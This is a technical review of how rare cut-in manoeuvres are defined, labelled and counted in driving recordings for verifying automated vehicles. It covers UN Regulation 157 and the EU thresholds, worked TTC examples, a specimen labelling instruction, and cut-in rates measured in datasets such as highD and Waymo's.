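# Labelling Rare Cut-In Scenarios for Autonomous-Vehicle Verification: Data Needs, Manual Cost and Alternatives

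## Why verifying an automated vehicle takes labelled cut-ins

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes itself for at least part of a journey. Before selling one, a manufacturer must convince an approval authority that the vehicle copes with the behaviour of other road users. Engineers call this work verification or validation. The vehicle must cope with cut-ins, for example, in which another vehicle changes lanes and ends up directly ahead. To prepare for these, engineers search recordings of real traffic for cut-ins and label them, noting which vehicle cut in and when. Ordinary cut-ins occur several times an hour in some recordings, but dangerous ones are rare, which is largely why a useful set of labels costs so much.

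### One cut-in, second by second

In an invented example, an automated vehicle drives along a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h). It is the ego vehicle, the one from whose position engineers describe the scene. A car in the lane to its right travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The gap between the ego vehicle's front bumper and the car's rear bumper starts at 40 m and shrinks by 10 m every second. After one second, the car starts to drift left. After two seconds, its front tyre is 30 cm over the lane marking. The ego vehicle's brakes take effect after a delay of 0.35 s, and it then slows at 6 m/s².

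| Time | What happens | Gap | Closing speed | TTC | Time headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Car ahead in the next lane | 40 m | 10 m/s | 4.0 s | 1.33 s |
| 1 s | Car starts to drift left | 30 m | 10 m/s | 3.0 s | 1.00 s |
| 2 s | Front tyre 30 cm over the marking | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.0 s | 0.67 s |
| 3 s | Ego vehicle braking | 11.3 m | 6.1 m/s | 1.8 s | 0.43 s |
| 4 s | Car centred in the ego vehicle's lane | 8.2 m | 0.1 m/s | about 80 s | 0.41 s |

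Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, which gives the time until contact if both vehicles keep their current speeds. TTC is hypothetical in the first rows because the vehicles are still in different lanes. Time headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, which gives the time the ego vehicle takes to reach the spot where the car's rear bumper is now.

The last row shows why engineers record both TTC and headway. The speeds match and TTC has risen sharply, so by that measure the danger has passed. But the ego vehicle is still following at 0.41 s, which leaves very little room if the car ahead brakes hard. Headway alone is not enough either. A car that cuts in at 33 m/s with the same 20 m gap is pulling away, so it has no TTC, yet the headway is the same 0.67 s.

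### What the rules require

Without braking, the two vehicles in the example would touch after four seconds. If the ego vehicle closes at speed v and brakes at a deceleration b after a delay t, it needs a gap of more than v × t + v²/(2b) metres to avoid a collision. Dividing that distance by v turns it into a TTC, so the vehicle can avoid the collision if TTC is greater than v/(2b) + t.

That is the cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems at up to 130 km/h. The text from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets b at 6 m/s² and t at 0.35 s. TTC is measured when the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m beyond the lane marking. The duty to avoid a collision applies if the other vehicle is slower, keeps its speed, and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 s, or a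 gap of just under 12 m. The example, at 2.0 s, is well within the range the system must handle. A gap of 10 m would have put it outside that range, though the system would still not be allowed to simply switch itself off.

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 is the EU's regulation for fully automated vehicles. The thresholds in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, fit the same formula with 0.25 s in place of 0.35 s, which makes the EU rule slightly stricter for an ordinary car. For a vehicle carrying standing or unbelted passengers, the regulation assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s², because harder braking would throw people over. This raises the threshold at 10 m/s to about 2.24 s. An automated car must therefore avoid a crash in the cut-in shown in the table, but an automated bus with standing passengers need not. Whether a cut-in is critical depends on both the cut-in and the vehicle,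 so a "critical" label means little unless the threshold is given with it.

Both regulations also require the approval authority to carry out or witness cut-in tests with different TTCs, distances and relative speeds, including some in which no vehicle could avoid the collision. The vehicle cutting in must hold its speed in some runs and accelerate or brake in others, and move sideways at different rates. Both regulations require tests with cars and motorcycles cutting in, and the EU list adds bicycles.

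Regulation 157 offers two models of what a competent and careful driver could manage, to help authorities pick cases. The simpler one allows 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s before deceleration starts. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) used the other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, in a test campaign on cut-ins and found that it could also sort the preventable cases by difficulty, which is useful to an authority that can do only a limited number of runs.

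Both sets of rules now apply. Regulation 157 entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. Two more recent packages of changes do not affect its cut-in rule. The supplement in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) concerned the system's own lane changes, and the proposals in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), which go to a vote in March 2027, concern approval procedure. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added a section on automated valet parking but did not change the general cut-in rule. Under the new section, a vehicle parking itself, at 30 km/h at most, must avoid every collision with road users cutting in, whatever the TTC.

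A broader UN regulation, for automated driving systems of all kinds, is close to entering into force. The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said it would enter into force in about a month, but the formal process takes longer. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's parties six months to object. The regulation can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and it fails if more than a fifth of the parties object.

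In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new regulation relies less on strict tests with pass marks and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale, and the safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence). If so, manufacturers will have to defend their own choice of test cases, and the data behind that choice will probably get more scrutiny.

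The regulatory demand for data is indirect. Under the EU text, a manufacturer that derives its own scenarios must support the assumptions in them with evidence, such as data collection campaigns, accident studies and evaluations of realistic driving behaviour. None of the cut-in provisions in the two current regulations specifies how many cut-ins must be recorded.

### Sorting driving into scenarios

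Manufacturers cannot practically show that an automated vehicle is safe by driving it until they have enough accident statistics. *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation of Highly Automated Driving* (Reichenbächer, Rasch and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that it would take at least 6.62 billion test kilometres on motorways to show that a system is twice as safe as a human driver. Manufacturers would have to repeat that driving after each software update.

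Scenario-based verification is the cheaper method. Engineers sort driving into types of situation, such as following a car, a cut-in, or the car ahead leaving the lane, and measure how often each type occurs and how it varies. They then test the vehicle on chosen cases, mostly in simulation but also on a track and on the road.

The type is a logical scenario: "a vehicle in the next lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane", with speeds and distances left open. Filling in the numbers gives a concrete scenario, like the one in the table above. Reichenbächer and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, vary the numbers between simulation runs and look for combinations in which the system fails. There are too many combinations to simulate them all, so they want to favour those that are likely enough in real traffic. They need recorded cut-ins to learn how gaps, speeds and the other values are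 distributed on real roads.

Choosing cases by how likely they are favours ordinary cut-ins, which are a poor test of emergency braking. The EU regulation separates nominal, or regular, scenarios from critical ones, which correspond to emergency operation. For critical scenarios, it calls for reasonably foreseeable parameter values, which should not be limited to those already recorded. Recordings can therefore help set the range of values in a test programme, but they can't supply all of it.

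In *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2023) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven companies in Sweden and concluded that no single approach finds the critical scenarios. They recommend combining several, and the approaches they discuss include mining recorded data, asking experts and searching in simulation. The sample is small and comes from one country.

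### From sensor recording to test case

The car in the example passes through several forms on its way to becoming a test.

A labelled cut-in starts as a recording of camera images, radar returns and perhaps laser-scanner points. Usually this is naturalistic driving data, meaning nobody staged the events. In each frame, a detector or a person draws a box around the car to mark its position and size. Linking the boxes from frame to frame produces a track, which records the car's position, size and heading over time. The track describes the car's motion but does not yet label any of it as a cut-in.

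The next step is the scenario label, such as "cut-in, from 1.0 s to 4.0 s, by track 17". A program uses the label and the track to calculate the parameters: a 20 m gap, a closing speed of 10 m/s, a sideways speed of a little over 1 m/s, and a TTC of 2.0 s at the marking. An engineer can then replay the cut-in in a simulator with those values or change them. For example, they can make the test harder by reducing the gap to 13 m, without waiting for such a cut-in to happen on the road.

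An object label is a box showing what is where at one instant, whereas a scenario label records what happened between two times. Scenario labels also depend on deciding when a lane change starts and ends, and competent people differ on this. A recording can have flawless boxes and no scenario labels, so it is easy to pay for one kind of label while needing the other.

People can label at either stage. They draw boxes to train and check detectors, and they correct tracks that break or jump from one vehicle to another. To label scenarios, they look at a video clip or a plotted trajectory and decide what it shows. Programs can also do much of this. Reichenbächer and colleagues match the objects that the vehicle's own sensors detect against a written description of a cut-in, without using training data.

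*Active Learning of Driving Scenario Trajectories* (Jarl, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2023) explains that people are still involved in labelling because written rules make mistakes on trajectories at the border between two classes and can miss behaviour that nobody thought to write a rule for. However, having annotators verify every label is too expensive. The paper's data came from Volvo Cars, where experts had sorted the trajectories by hand into cut-ins and vehicles driving past on the left or right. The largest version of the dataset has 2,836 trajectories, a third of them cut-ins.

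Foretellix's *Vehicle Cut In evaluation scenario*, from the documentation of a commercial verification tool, sorts cut-ins by time to collision (TTC) at the end of the lane change, in half-second steps up to 6 s. It also sorts them by the intruder's position within the lane, in quarter-metre steps across 4 m. Combining the two gives 192 cells. A few hundred recorded cut-ins would leave many of these cells empty, and those with a short TTC are the most likely to be empty.

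### What the labels are for

One use of labelled cut-ins is to estimate exposure, the number of cut-ins per hour or kilometre of driving. The estimate requires a complete count over a known amount of driving, so even a large collection of interesting clips is not enough.

Labelled cut-ins are also used to describe how cut-ins vary. Here a missed cut-in matters less, as long as the misses are not all of one kind, and timing matters more. If the label in the example put the tyre over the marking half a second early, the recorded TTC would be 2.5 s instead of 2.0 s. Enough errors like that would make the simulated cut-ins gentler than the real ones.

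The remaining use of the labels is to check the programs that detect cut-ins. Suppose a person has labelled 1,000 short clips, and a program has flagged some of the same clips as possible cut-ins.

| | Really a cut-in | Not a cut-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the program | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged clips that contain a cut-in, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Recall is the share of real cut-ins that the program flagged, here 40 out of 60, or 0.67. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a program can't get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy would be a poor measure because the program is right on 97% of the clips, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 94%.

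Precision and recall also correct the exposure estimate. The program flagged 50 clips, and 50 × 0.80 / 0.67 gives about 60, the true number of clips with a cut-in. Recall takes more labour to measure than precision, because someone has to search the clips the program passed over, where only 20 in 950 contain a cut-in, as well as check the 50 it flagged.

All of these figures also give every cut-in equal weight. Suppose three of the 60 had a TTC below 1.5 s at the marking, and all three were among the 20 the program missed. Precision, recall and F1 would be unchanged, but recall for those critical cut-ins would be zero.

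## Defining a cut-in so that people and programs label it alike

Labelling requires a more specific definition of a cut-in than a lane change that ends directly ahead of the ego vehicle. *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories* (2020) notes that many definitions are in use and adopts one that counts only vehicles that come from the left lane and stay ahead for at least 2 s.

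A rule that counts only cut-ins from the left can discard many cases. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second recordings made by Waymo's automated vehicles in US cities. They found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo vehicle, of which 409 came from the right, as did the one in the motorway example.

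### What a definition has to settle

The example also shows how much depends on the moment of crossing. Suppose that the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the car is 1.8 m wide, and it moves sideways at a steady 1.17 m/s. Ignoring the width of the marking, the cut-in then unfolds like this:

| Moment | Time | Gap | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car starts to drift | 1.0 s | 30.0 m | 3.0 s |
| Car's centre is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | 1.3 s | 26.8 m | 2.7 s |
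| Front tyre reaches the marking | 1.7 s | 22.7 m | 2.3 s |
| Front tyre is 0.3 m past the marking | 2.0 s | 20.0 m | 2.0 s |
| Car's centre crosses the marking | 2.5 s | 15.1 m | 1.7 s |
| Far-side wheels are across | 3.3 s | 9.8 m | 2.2 s |

The TTC of the same cut-in ranges from 3.0 s to 1.7 s, depending on the row. The last two rows are measured after the ego vehicle starts braking at 2.35 s, so they reflect its reaction and not only the other driver's manoeuvre.

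The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) alone uses four of these moments. In its simpler driver model, the human driver starts to perceive a cut-in once the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The collision duty uses the moment when the tyre is 0.3 m past the marking. The automated vehicle's own lane change manoeuvre starts when its front tyre crosses the marking and ends when its rear wheels are fully across.

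*TrafficNet* (2017), a library of scenarios from naturalistic driving, avoids the choice by storing separate timestamps for the near wheels, the vehicle's centre and the far wheels in each lane change. This helps only if positions are sampled often enough. The method in *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) compares positions once a second, during which the gap in the example shrinks by up to 10 m.

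Lane changes begin gradually, so the start needs a threshold too. In *Why Studying Cut-ins?*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set the start at the beginning of the earliest one-second period before the crossing in which the sideways speed towards the new lane never falls and reaches at least 0.15 m/s. They set the end at the moment from which the sideways speed stays at or below 0.1 m/s for one second. Taking the earliest match could put the start far too early if a car wanders towards the line, straightens up and changes lanes several seconds later.

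*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) defines the manoeuvre by distance instead. It starts when the vehicle has completed 5% of its total sideways shift and ends at 95%. In the example, that is from 1.15 s to 3.85 s.

A limit on the gap is clear only if the definition states which points the gap is measured between. Alhuraish and colleagues accept a vehicle if its front bumper is within 25 m of the vehicle behind, but they measure the gap from its rear bumper. For a car 4.5 m long, this limits the gap to about 20 m. They also report a median gap at entry of 7.58 m and a median smallest gap during the lane change of 12.10 m, although the smallest gap can't be larger than the gap at entry. The difference is about one car length, so they may have measured one of the two gaps between vehicle centres.

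The last choice is whether the ego vehicle must already have been following another vehicle, its leader. If so, the vehicle cutting in has to fit between two others, and simulating the event takes three vehicles instead of two. Song (2026) requires a leader in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, which studies how drivers compete for space. Song also requires a time gap of 1.0 to 4.5 s between the leader and the vehicle behind, and a speed difference of 0.9 to 8.9 m/s between the vehicle cutting in and the one it cuts off. These conditions must last at least a second. The motorway example does not meet this definition because it has no leader and the speeds differ by 10 m/s.

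### Four definitions side by side

None of the definitions below requires a lead vehicle. They come from a regulation, a statistical study of lane changes, a commercial tool for searching driving data, and a study of how closely people cut in on automated vehicles.

| | Regulation 157 (collision duty) | Lu and colleagues | Foretellix | Alhuraish and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Sideways movement visible for at least 0.72 s before the crossing | Sideways speed builds up to 0.15 m/s | Vehicles in different lanes, same direction, within the headway range | Vehicle's centre crosses a sideways threshold |
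| Crossing | Front tyre 0.3 m past the marking | Vehicle's lane number changes in the data | Other vehicle is in the ego vehicle's lane | Same moment as the start |
| End | Not defined | Sideways speed at most 0.1 m/s for 1 s | Other vehicle ahead in the same lane | Vehicle settles within 1.5 m of the lane centre |
| Largest gap | None, but TTC must exceed a threshold | 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 m at the start | 5 s of headway by default | 25 m at the crossing, from the front bumper |
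| Speeds | Other vehicle slower, at constant speed | Both above 1 m/s | No condition | Other vehicle at least 2 m/s |

The regulation's annex describes a cut-in as happening when another vehicle "suddenly merges in front" of the automated one, but doesn't define "suddenly". Its second driver model compares the time the other vehicle needs to close the sideways distance with the time the ego vehicle needs to get completely past it, plus 0.1 s. If the sideways time is shorter, the other vehicle is a potential risk. This test doesn't use lane markings, and in the example the car meets it as soon as it starts to drift. A team that wants to use its labels with both driver models therefore needs to keep the whole track, because a single crossing time isn't enough.

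Foretellix has the broadest definition. Its default headway limit is 5 s, which is 150 m at 30 m/s. By default, the lane-change phase may last at most 3 s, so the search can miss slow lane changes. The sample code in the documentation raises the headway limit to 6 s, and users can change nearly every other value, so two teams could run a search under the same name and get different sets of cut-ins.

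The detector that Alhuraish and colleagues built mostly finds cut-ins outside the regulation's collision duty. In 91.4% of the 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo vehicle, the other vehicle was at least as fast, so only 61 have a time to collision. They therefore had to grade severity by the gap alone, and 9.1% of the cut-ins counted as critical because the gap was under 5 m. The detector also requires a lane change to last between 0.5 and 6 s, and the median was 0.60 s, suspiciously close to the minimum. It starts timing only when the vehicle's centre crosses the threshold, which leaves out much of the movement, so the minimum probably removed some real cut-ins.

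### Do cut-ins differ from other lane changes?

If cut-ins were a distinct kind of behaviour, the data might show where to put the limit. Lu and colleagues tested this on highD, which contains drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles at six sites on German motorways. They started with about 12,000 lane changes and kept 3,787 after removing those with no vehicle behind in the new lane, those where the vehicle behind changed partway through, and those where either vehicle was almost stationary.

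They then split these into cut-ins and other lane changes at each of their five gap limits. For both the vehicle changing lanes and the one behind it, they computed accelerations and speed changes in several time windows around the start and the crossing. To compare the groups they used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. The test does not need the values to follow a bell curve. With the limit at 20 m, the averages include these:

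| Measure | Vehicle | Cut-ins | Other lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total speed change, from 4 s before the start to 1 s after | Changing lanes | 0.97 m/s | 0.85 m/s |
| Highest acceleration, within 1 s of the crossing | Changing lanes | 0.22 m/s² | 0.30 m/s² |
| Share of time spent accelerating, within 1 s of the crossing | Changing lanes | 46% | 55% |
| Hardest braking, from 4 s before the start to 1 s after | Behind | 0.11 m/s² | 0.10 m/s² |
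| Total speed change, within 1 s of the crossing | Behind | 0.28 m/s | 0.38 m/s |

All 135 comparisons in the paper's tables are significant at the 5% level. Lu and colleagues suggest that a driver cutting in adjusts speed more beforehand to create a safe gap, and then has less room to accelerate. That seems plausible. Their suggestion that the driver behind brakes more urgently is harder to accept, because the difference is about 0.01 m/s², compared with the 6 m/s² assumed for emergency braking in Regulation 157. The tables cover only six of the 20 possible combinations of measure, vehicle and moment, so it is unclear whether the others differ.

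The results don't show a natural gap limit either. As the limit rises from 10 to 30 m, the average peak acceleration in cut-ins (within 1 s of the crossing) increases gradually from 0.20 to 0.24 m/s². Cut-ins do seem to differ from other lane changes on average, but whoever writes the definition still has to choose the limit.

### How thresholds change the count

The gap limit strongly affects how many lane changes count as cut-ins. With a limit of 10 m, Lu and colleagues counted 458 cut-ins, or 12% of the lane changes. The count was 760 at 15 m, 991 at 20 m, 1,219 at 25 m and 1,395 at 30 m, or 37%. They consider the 75 m allowed in an earlier study too far for a cut-in. But a gap limit doesn't account for closing speed. The car in the example starts to drift 30 m ahead, so four of the five limits would exclude it, even though its TTC is down to 2.3 s when its front tyre reaches the marking.

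De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, counted cut-ins in the same recordings differently. They treated every vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle, able to see 100 m, and found 2,992 cut-ins. For their simulations they kept only the 362 (about 12%) in which the entering vehicle was slower than 95% of the ego vehicle's speed and the headway was under 2 s.

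Even these 362 cut-ins are not necessarily dangerous. A vehicle entering at 95% of the ego vehicle's speed with a headway of 2 s has a TTC of 40 s. De Gelder and Op den Camp note that the original data contained no near-collisions. To produce collisions, they simulated each cut-in at ten starting headways, from 2.0 s down to 0.2 s.

It is usually better to label broadly and apply such thresholds afterwards. A team that has labelled all 2,992 cut-ins can pick out the 362 with a short calculation and repeat it if the threshold changes. If it had labelled only the 362, it would have to go back to the recordings.

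### Borderline cases

In a double cut-in, two vehicles enter one after the other. If the second enters between the first and the ego vehicle, both have cut in on the ego vehicle. If it enters ahead of the first, it has cut in on the first vehicle only. Lu and colleagues' filter would drop some double cut-ins, because a different vehicle can end up behind the first while the first is still moving over.

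A decelerating cut-in can look harmless when the vehicle crosses the line. Alhuraish and colleagues replay one in which the other vehicle is initially faster than the Waymo vehicle, so there is no time to collision (TTC). It begins to brake as it crosses the line, when the gap is 7.6 m and TTC is 2.5 s. Once it has merged, the gap is 5.0 m and TTC is 1.1 s. The regulation's collision duty assumes that the vehicle cutting in keeps its speed, as does the simplest of the simulation models that de Gelder and Op den Camp compare. Another model in their comparison includes the average acceleration or braking during the manoeuvre. Calculating these values requires a label that covers some time after the lane change.

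Cut-throughs are hard to label consistently because people use the word for different manoeuvres. Mammen and colleagues sort about 44,600 motorway manoeuvres into six classes, two of which are cut-throughs. They describe a cut-through in the main text as a vehicle crossing several lanes in one continuous motion, but in the appendix as a vehicle crossing the ego vehicle's lane and then returning to its original lane. Their parameter program treats any track with a total sideways shift below 0.5 m as lane-keeping, so it would miss a vehicle that returned to where it started.

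An abandoned lane change would disappear in the same way, because Song would record it as "stay", along with vehicles that never moved over. Yet the regulation's crossing point is only 0.3 m past the marking, so the ego vehicle may have to brake for a vehicle that then turns back. It makes sense to give these cases their own label.

Some definitions of a cut-in exclude merges from a slip road. Song counts cut-ins among the lane changes that drivers make by choice, which excludes a driver whose lane is ending. The vehicle behind faces the same gap and closing speed either way, so a merge can be labelled as a cut-in, with an extra tag that lets users filter merges out.

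On a curve, a program that measures positions from the ego vehicle's heading could place a car in the wrong lane. If the bend has a radius of 500 m, a car 60 m ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane is about 3.6 m to one side of that heading, or roughly a lane width. The program could place it in the next lane and then report a cut-in when the road straightens. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* avoids this by measuring distances along and across the road. Alhuraish and colleagues use the Waymo vehicle's heading, but at 25 m the error on the same bend is only about 0.6 m.

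The ego vehicle can also create the pattern by changing lanes and ending up behind another vehicle. Foretellix records whether the ego vehicle changed lanes, which makes these cases easy to check.

### A specimen labelling instruction

The instruction below is for motorway recordings with tracks. Its numbers are judgement calls, and several come from the definitions above. Labellers who follow it will apply the same rules, though they will still disagree about some clips. For the car in the example, the instruction gives a start at 1.0 s, a crossing at 2.0 s and an end at about 4.0 s.

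1. Label a cut-in when another vehicle changes lanes, from either side, and settles in the ego vehicle's lane with nothing between the two. Do not label one if only the ego vehicle changed lanes.
2. Start: the last moment before the crossing when the other vehicle's sideways speed was below 0.15 m/s.
3. Crossing: the moment when the outer edge of its front tyre is 0.3 m past the marking. If there is no marking, use the lane boundary on the map. On curves, measure along and across the road.
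4. End: the moment from which its sideways speed stays at or below 0.1 m/s for 1 s. Keep the track for another 3 s, so that later braking is included.
5. Gap: measure from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the other vehicle's rear bumper at the crossing. Include every cut-in with a headway of up to 5 s. Do not judge whether it was dangerous; a program will calculate that.
6. Leader: give the track number of the vehicle the ego vehicle was following at the start, if it was within 100 m. Otherwise write "none".
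7. If two vehicles enter, decide on each separately. Label only those that were directly ahead of the ego vehicle at their own crossing.
8. If the vehicle passes the crossing point but leaves on the far side without settling, label it "cut-through", wherever it goes next. If it turns back to its original lane without settling, label it "abandoned", and use the moment it turns back as the end. If it never reaches the crossing point, do not label it.
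9. If the vehicle's own lane was ending, label the cut-in as usual and add the tag "merge".
10. If the recording starts or stops during the manoeuvre, add the tag "incomplete" and leave the missing time blank. If you cannot decide, choose "unsure" and write down which rule caused the doubt.

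## How often cut-ins occur and how much driving must be recorded

Cut-ins are frequent in ordinary driving. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), de Gelder and Op den Camp used recordings of 20 experienced drivers in the Netherlands, each of whom drove the same 50 km route six times. The 63 hours of driving contained 297 cut-ins, or 4.7 an hour, and 291 cases of catching up with a slower vehicle.

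A program found these cut-ins by searching for vehicles that became the ego vehicle's leader while changing lanes, so its errors affect the rate. If it missed one cut-in in ten and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 5.2 an hour. The published figures imply about 6,000 km in 63 hours, an average of 95 km/h, which is fast for a route that includes urban roads. A rate per kilometre based on these figures may therefore be unreliable.

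Nice, Bunting and colleagues (2021) encountered cut-ins incidentally in *CAN Coach*, while studying whether sounds could help drivers keep a steady time gap to the car ahead. Their six drivers had an average of 2.6 cut-ins each on drives of about 57 minutes. They chose a remote freeway and off-peak hours to avoid other traffic, so a low figure is to be expected.

The rate seems much higher in the Waymo recordings. Alhuraish and colleagues found their 706 cut-ins in 25,906 clips of 9.1 seconds each, about 65 hours in total.

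| Recordings | Cut-ins | Hours | Cut-ins per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Dutch route | 297 | 63 | 4.7 |
| CAN Coach, remote freeway | about 16 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Waymo clips, ahead of the Waymo vehicle | 706 | 65 | 10.8 |

The last figure does not show how often cut-ins occur in normal driving, because Waymo chose the clips for what happens in them. The other two show that ordinary cut-ins, at least, are not rare. On the Dutch route, one occurred every 13 minutes.

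### Critical cut-ins

The nearest thing to a measured rate of critical cut-ins also comes from the Dutch recordings. Regulation 157 requires that the system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and de Gelder and Op den Camp wanted to quantify "foreseeable". They calculated how extreme a cut-in must be for a driver to encounter it less than once in 10 hours of driving, or once in 100 hours. One of their measures was the speed of the vehicle cutting in divided by the speed of the ego vehicle.

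They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves for extreme values, to the lowest tenth of these ratios, about 30 cut-ins with ratios below 0.91. Under mild conditions, values beyond a high enough threshold follow such a curve whatever the rest of the data looks like. These slow cut-ins occurred 4.71 × 0.1 = 0.47 times an hour. A rate of 0.1 an hour is 21% of that, so the corresponding ratio is the 21st percentile of the fitted distribution.

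| Speed ratio | How often | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 4.7 times an hour | 297 cut-ins |
| Below 0.91 | Once in about 2 hours | About 30 cut-ins |
| Below 0.81 | Once in 10 hours | Fitted curve; about 6 expected in 63 hours |
| Below 0.42 | Once in 100 hours | Fitted curve; fewer than 1 expected in 63 hours |

The last row is a shaky extrapolation. The paper's other method, which estimates the whole distribution instead of only its tail, gives limits of 0.70 and 0.10. The two sets are not strictly comparable, because the second method also sets a smallest gap, but the difference shows that we can learn little about events this rare from 63 hours of driving.

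A slow vehicle that cuts in 100 m ahead poses little danger, so a low speed ratio alone does not make a cut-in critical. The motorway example has a ratio of 0.67, which occurs roughly once in 27 hours according to the fitted curve. Cut-ins with both this ratio and a gap of 20 m must be rarer still.

In the Waymo clips, about 64 of the 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo vehicle had a gap under 5 m, as did 14.4% of the 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles. But the gap was closing in only a few of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo vehicle, and half of those had a time to collision (TTC) above 10.2 s. About 30 had a lower TTC, and even 10 s is comfortable.

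De Gelder and Op den Camp counted 2,992 cut-ins in highD, and none was a near-collision. A recording can therefore contain thousands of cut-ins without one that calls for emergency braking.

### Why recordings misstate the rate

Manufacturers use these rates in safety arguments. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system misjudges a situation. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that under this standard the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable only if their probability meets set targets. They conclude that a manufacturer has to know how often such scenarios occur. A rate measured on roads unlike those where the system will drive would make the safety argument wrong.

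**Road, region and traffic.** The Dutch figure averages over urban roads, rural roads and motorways in one area, so the rate would differ with another mix of roads. Sites of the same general type also differ. *CitySim* (2022) reports 8,873 cut-ins in its drone recordings of two locations, compared with 5,468 in highD and 2,907 in NGSIM, an older American dataset. One of the two CitySim locations also had more cut-ins with a short TTC than highD did.

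Those counts are not rates, and they too depend on how a cut-in is defined, as Lu and colleagues showed with their gap limits. A camera above a road records cut-ins on every passing vehicle, so converting a count to a rate means dividing it by the total time all the vehicles spent in view. If 6,000 vehicles each spend 15 seconds in view, they total 25 vehicle-hours, and 100 cut-ins would be a rate of 4 per vehicle-hour.

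*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how Waymo assembled its dataset. Waymo used database queries to find situations such as merges, lane changes, close proximity and high acceleration in a body of driving "orders of magnitude larger" than the 574 hours it released. Each 20-second segment has the interaction of interest near its middle. This selection suits research on predicting what other road users will do next, but it removes the uneventful hours needed to calculate how often cut-ins occur. Without an exact size for the original body of driving, nobody outside the company can correct for this selection.

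A dataset chosen this way exaggerates frequency, but it may understate danger. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's clips with footage of driverless taxis and the traffic around them, which they filmed from a helicopter over Phoenix and nearby Chandler in January 2023. The clips underrepresented short headways and abrupt braking. Of the 38 times a vehicle in Phoenix braked to a stop behind another, five followed a course that was very unlikely judging by the Waymo data.

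Smoothing may be part of the reason. Waymo's software estimates each vehicle's position from both earlier and later frames, which removes noise but can flatten a sudden stop. Zhang and colleagues are cautious about the cause because the two datasets differ in many other ways. The Waymo clips date from before 2021 and cover six cities, while the Phoenix footage shows newer driving software, mostly on a few roads, in clear weather. Some of their samples are also tiny, with only seven cases of a driverless taxi following a human driver away from a traffic light.

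Their comparison for human drivers is more relevant to cut-ins, since humans do most of the cutting in, but the evidence is mixed. The headways of human drivers leaving traffic lights did not differ significantly between Phoenix and the Waymo clips. However, headways for the second car in the queue averaged 2.89 s in the clips, compared with 2.31 s in an earlier study that used traffic cameras at three American intersections.

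Researchers sometimes remove cut-ins from their data on purpose. Nice and colleagues discarded the data around cut-ins because the cut-ins disturbed their experiment. They used simple cut-offs, such as dropping the slowest tenth of all speed readings. Counting cut-ins in the cleaned data would give a rate that is far too low.

A driver who leaves a long gap gives others room to cut in. *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2020) describes tests with a line of cars using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set headway. The team tried several headway settings but switched to the shortest because so many other road users cut in. An automated vehicle that follows at 2 s may therefore meet more cut-ins than the human drivers in the recordings its makers used.

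Alhuraish and colleagues instead suggest that the Waymo vehicle's larger gap gives others fewer opportunities to cut in. They found 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human-driven vehicles as ahead of the Waymo vehicle. Their explanation is doubtful because each clip contains one Waymo vehicle but often many human-driven ones, and they counted cut-ins ahead of any of those within 75 m. If a typical clip had more than 4.5 such vehicles, drivers cut in ahead of each one less often, on average, than ahead of the Waymo vehicle. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the larger gap may create the space for cut-ins.

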